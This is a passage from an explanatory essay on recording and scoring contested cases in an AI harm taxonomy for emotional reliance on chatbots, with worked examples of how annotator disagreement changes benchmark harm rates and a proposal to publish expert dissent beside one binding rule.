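The interim ruling needs a justification other than where the first draft happened to put the case. In this example, the group might explain that the database is for incidents that left someone worse off, and that eight votes out of 15 are too few to establish that these users are worse off. A group with a different purpose could reasonably rule the other way on the same votes.

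The type of disagreement should also determine what happens before the review. For the factual part, Saeri and colleagues suggest adversarial collaboration, in which opponents work together on their disagreement. The clinicians and users could agree in advance on which users to follow, how long to follow them, and what would count as becoming isolated. For the part about values, the panel could instead hear from contented heavy users and their families, who may have reasons that nobody on the panel has considered.

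### From a disputed boundary to a score

People who measure harms need to know which boundaries are in dispute. Taxonomy maintainers can label each case "core" if the panel included it, "excluded" if the panel rejected it, or "contested" if the panel stayed divided. They should also tag each contested case with the letter of the disputed statement. If they later change the ruling on statement C, for example, they can then find the affected cases without rereading the rest.

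Many datasets keep only one final label for each case. *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (2026) describes a typical procedure for posts on the social network Bluesky. Two annotators labelled every post, and a third settled most of their disagreements. The first two disagreed on 163 posts that fell under moderation and 120 that came close to it, but on none of the safe posts. Someone who sees only the final labels can't tell whether the first two annotators agreed on a post or the third decided it.

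Annotators can disagree on a large part of a dataset. *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (2026) found that annotators of HateXplain, a collection of social media posts, disagreed on 48.7% of the 15,383 posts in its training set. On 405 of 950 disputed posts in the test set, they agreed that the post was objectionable but disagreed on whether it was hate speech or merely offensive.

Researchers now often treat differences between annotators' labels as information, and call them "human label variation". *What Majority Labels Hide* (2026) cites work by Pavlick and Kwiatkowski on judging whether one sentence follows from another. Disagreement persisted as the researchers collected more ratings, so noise alone could not explain it. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (2026) separates what annotators believe the right label is from how reliably they record that belief. A steering group can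 estimate this reliability by having the same person label some cases twice.

Differences in belief are a good reason to keep every annotator's label. *Instance-Level Costs for Nuanced Classifier Evaluation* (2026) cites an extensive comparison of ways to train models on disputed labels. Two simple methods, training on the full distribution of votes and treating each annotator's judgement as a separate example, outperformed more complex ones. Researchers can also score a model by how closely its predictions match the distribution of human votes. But a correct prediction that 53% of people would object to a conversation does not show whether a company should block it.

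Individual labels also let readers calculate a result under different definitions. In *DisaBench* (2026), a test of how language models treat disability, annotators judged 525 prompt-response pairs and disagreed on 143. Another person then ruled 57 of the disputed pairs harmful and 86 safe. The published rates imply that the annotators had agreed that 67 of the other 382 pairs were harmful, so the overall rate depends heavily on how the disputed pairs are counted.

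| Treatment of the 143 disputed pairs | Harmful pairs | Rate of harm |
|---|---|---|
| Count all of them as safe | 67 of 525 | 12.8% |
| Leave them out | 67 of 382 | 17.5% |
| Follow the fifth person's rulings | 124 of 525 | 23.6% |
| Count all of them as harmful | 210 of 525 | 40.0% |

The benchmark reports rates of 17.5% and 23.6%. The other two rates show how much the result could have changed if a stricter or more lenient person had made the rulings. That range may matter more here than in most datasets, because each annotator gave the highest harm ratings to categories close to their own experience of disability, and even a careful adjudicator has only one set of experiences.

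The choice of definition can even change which product looks safer. Suppose a benchmark for emotional reliance has 200 test conversations. Chatbot X encourages core cases of reliance in 20 conversations and contested cases, such as statement C, in 30 others. Chatbot Y encourages core cases in 28 and contested cases in 5 others. X has a harm rate of 10% and Y has 14% if the category excludes contested cases, but the rates rise to 25% and 16.5% if it includes them. An accurate summary is that X does better on the narrow definition and Y does better on the broad one.

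One compromise is to count each contested case as eight fifteenths of a harm, because eight of the 15 experts voted to include it. X would then score 18% and Y about 15%. This has the same problem as the average of 5.2, because no expert proposed a definition that gives those scores. Weighted scores can show how a randomly chosen panellist would judge a chatbot on average, but they shouldn't replace the scores under definitions that people hold.

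Rankings of AI systems may stay the same when the definition of harm changes. In *RAG-Safety-Bench* (2026), automated safety judges agreed only moderately on individual cases (Fleiss' kappa of 0.56), but the overall trends were mostly the same whichever judge the researchers used. The judges also differed in which kinds of harm they flagged most readily, so a ranking that holds for harm in general may not hold for emotional reliance. *STABLEVAL* (2026) explicitly aims for stable rankings, which suit a buyer who only wants to know which of two systems is safer, but a regulator that sets a maximum rate of harm needs the rates themselves.

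Reporting a score for every possible definition soon becomes impractical, since five disputed boundaries give 32 combinations of rulings. A benchmark can instead report the score under the official ruling, the scores with all contested cases excluded and with all of them included, and the effect of each boundary on its own. *Rethinking Ground Truth* (2026) takes a related approach, evaluating models separately on the cases where annotators agree and those where they disagree, so a high score on one group can't hide a low score on the other.

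Some datasets already keep part of this information. *SafeTutors* (2026), a benchmark for AI tutors, had 57 questions on which two stages of checking gave inconsistent results. The researchers removed 21 that did not test the intended risk. They kept the other 36, which were valid but could belong to more than one category, and marked them in the data. *You're Right, Let Me Fix It* (2026), a study of AI agents facing false accusations, keeps the experts' original labels and requires new labels for the affected cases whenever the scoring rule changes. A harm taxonomy could adopt both practices with little extra work.

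### One rule with visible dissent

Users and regulators need one rule. A company has to know whether it must report an incident, even when experts are split on whether the category covers it. A labeller needs an answer before moving on to the next conversation, and a newspaper will probably print a single figure. If the taxonomy offers several definitions, companies will choose the one that makes their products look best.

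The maintainers can make one ruling binding and publish the dissent beside it, as supreme courts in many countries do. Judges who lose a vote publish their reasons, but the majority's judgment still binds everyone involved. On statement C, the official rule would be that the category doesn't cover contented heavy use, and companies and labellers would have to follow it until the maintainers changed it. A company could publish a score under another definition, but only alongside the official score.

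Publishing the dissent can still weaken a rule. A company's lawyers may quote the seven experts who opposed including a case, and a regulator may find it harder to defend a decision that passed narrowly. But hiding the vote wouldn't solve this, because opponents could ask other experts, find that about half disagree, and accuse the regulator of inventing a consensus. Publishing the reasons at least shows that the regulator considered the objections before deciding.

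The dissent may also distract labellers, who might follow their own view instead of the ruling if they know that seven of 15 experts share it. They should therefore work from a short document that gives the official answer, while the dissent record stays available to those who revise the taxonomy or interpret its figures. Labellers could report objections in a separate field, so that disagreeing with a rule doesn't make their labels inconsistent.

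Different users of the category may also need different rulings. A regulator could reasonably exclude statement C from mandatory reporting, since a company can't report every customer who enjoys a chatbot for six hours a day. Researchers studying whether such customers later become ill would need to include them. If both keep the mark "contested: C", they can still compare their figures. And if the regulator decides in 2027 to include these customers, it can recalculate the earlier totals without anyone rereading the conversations.
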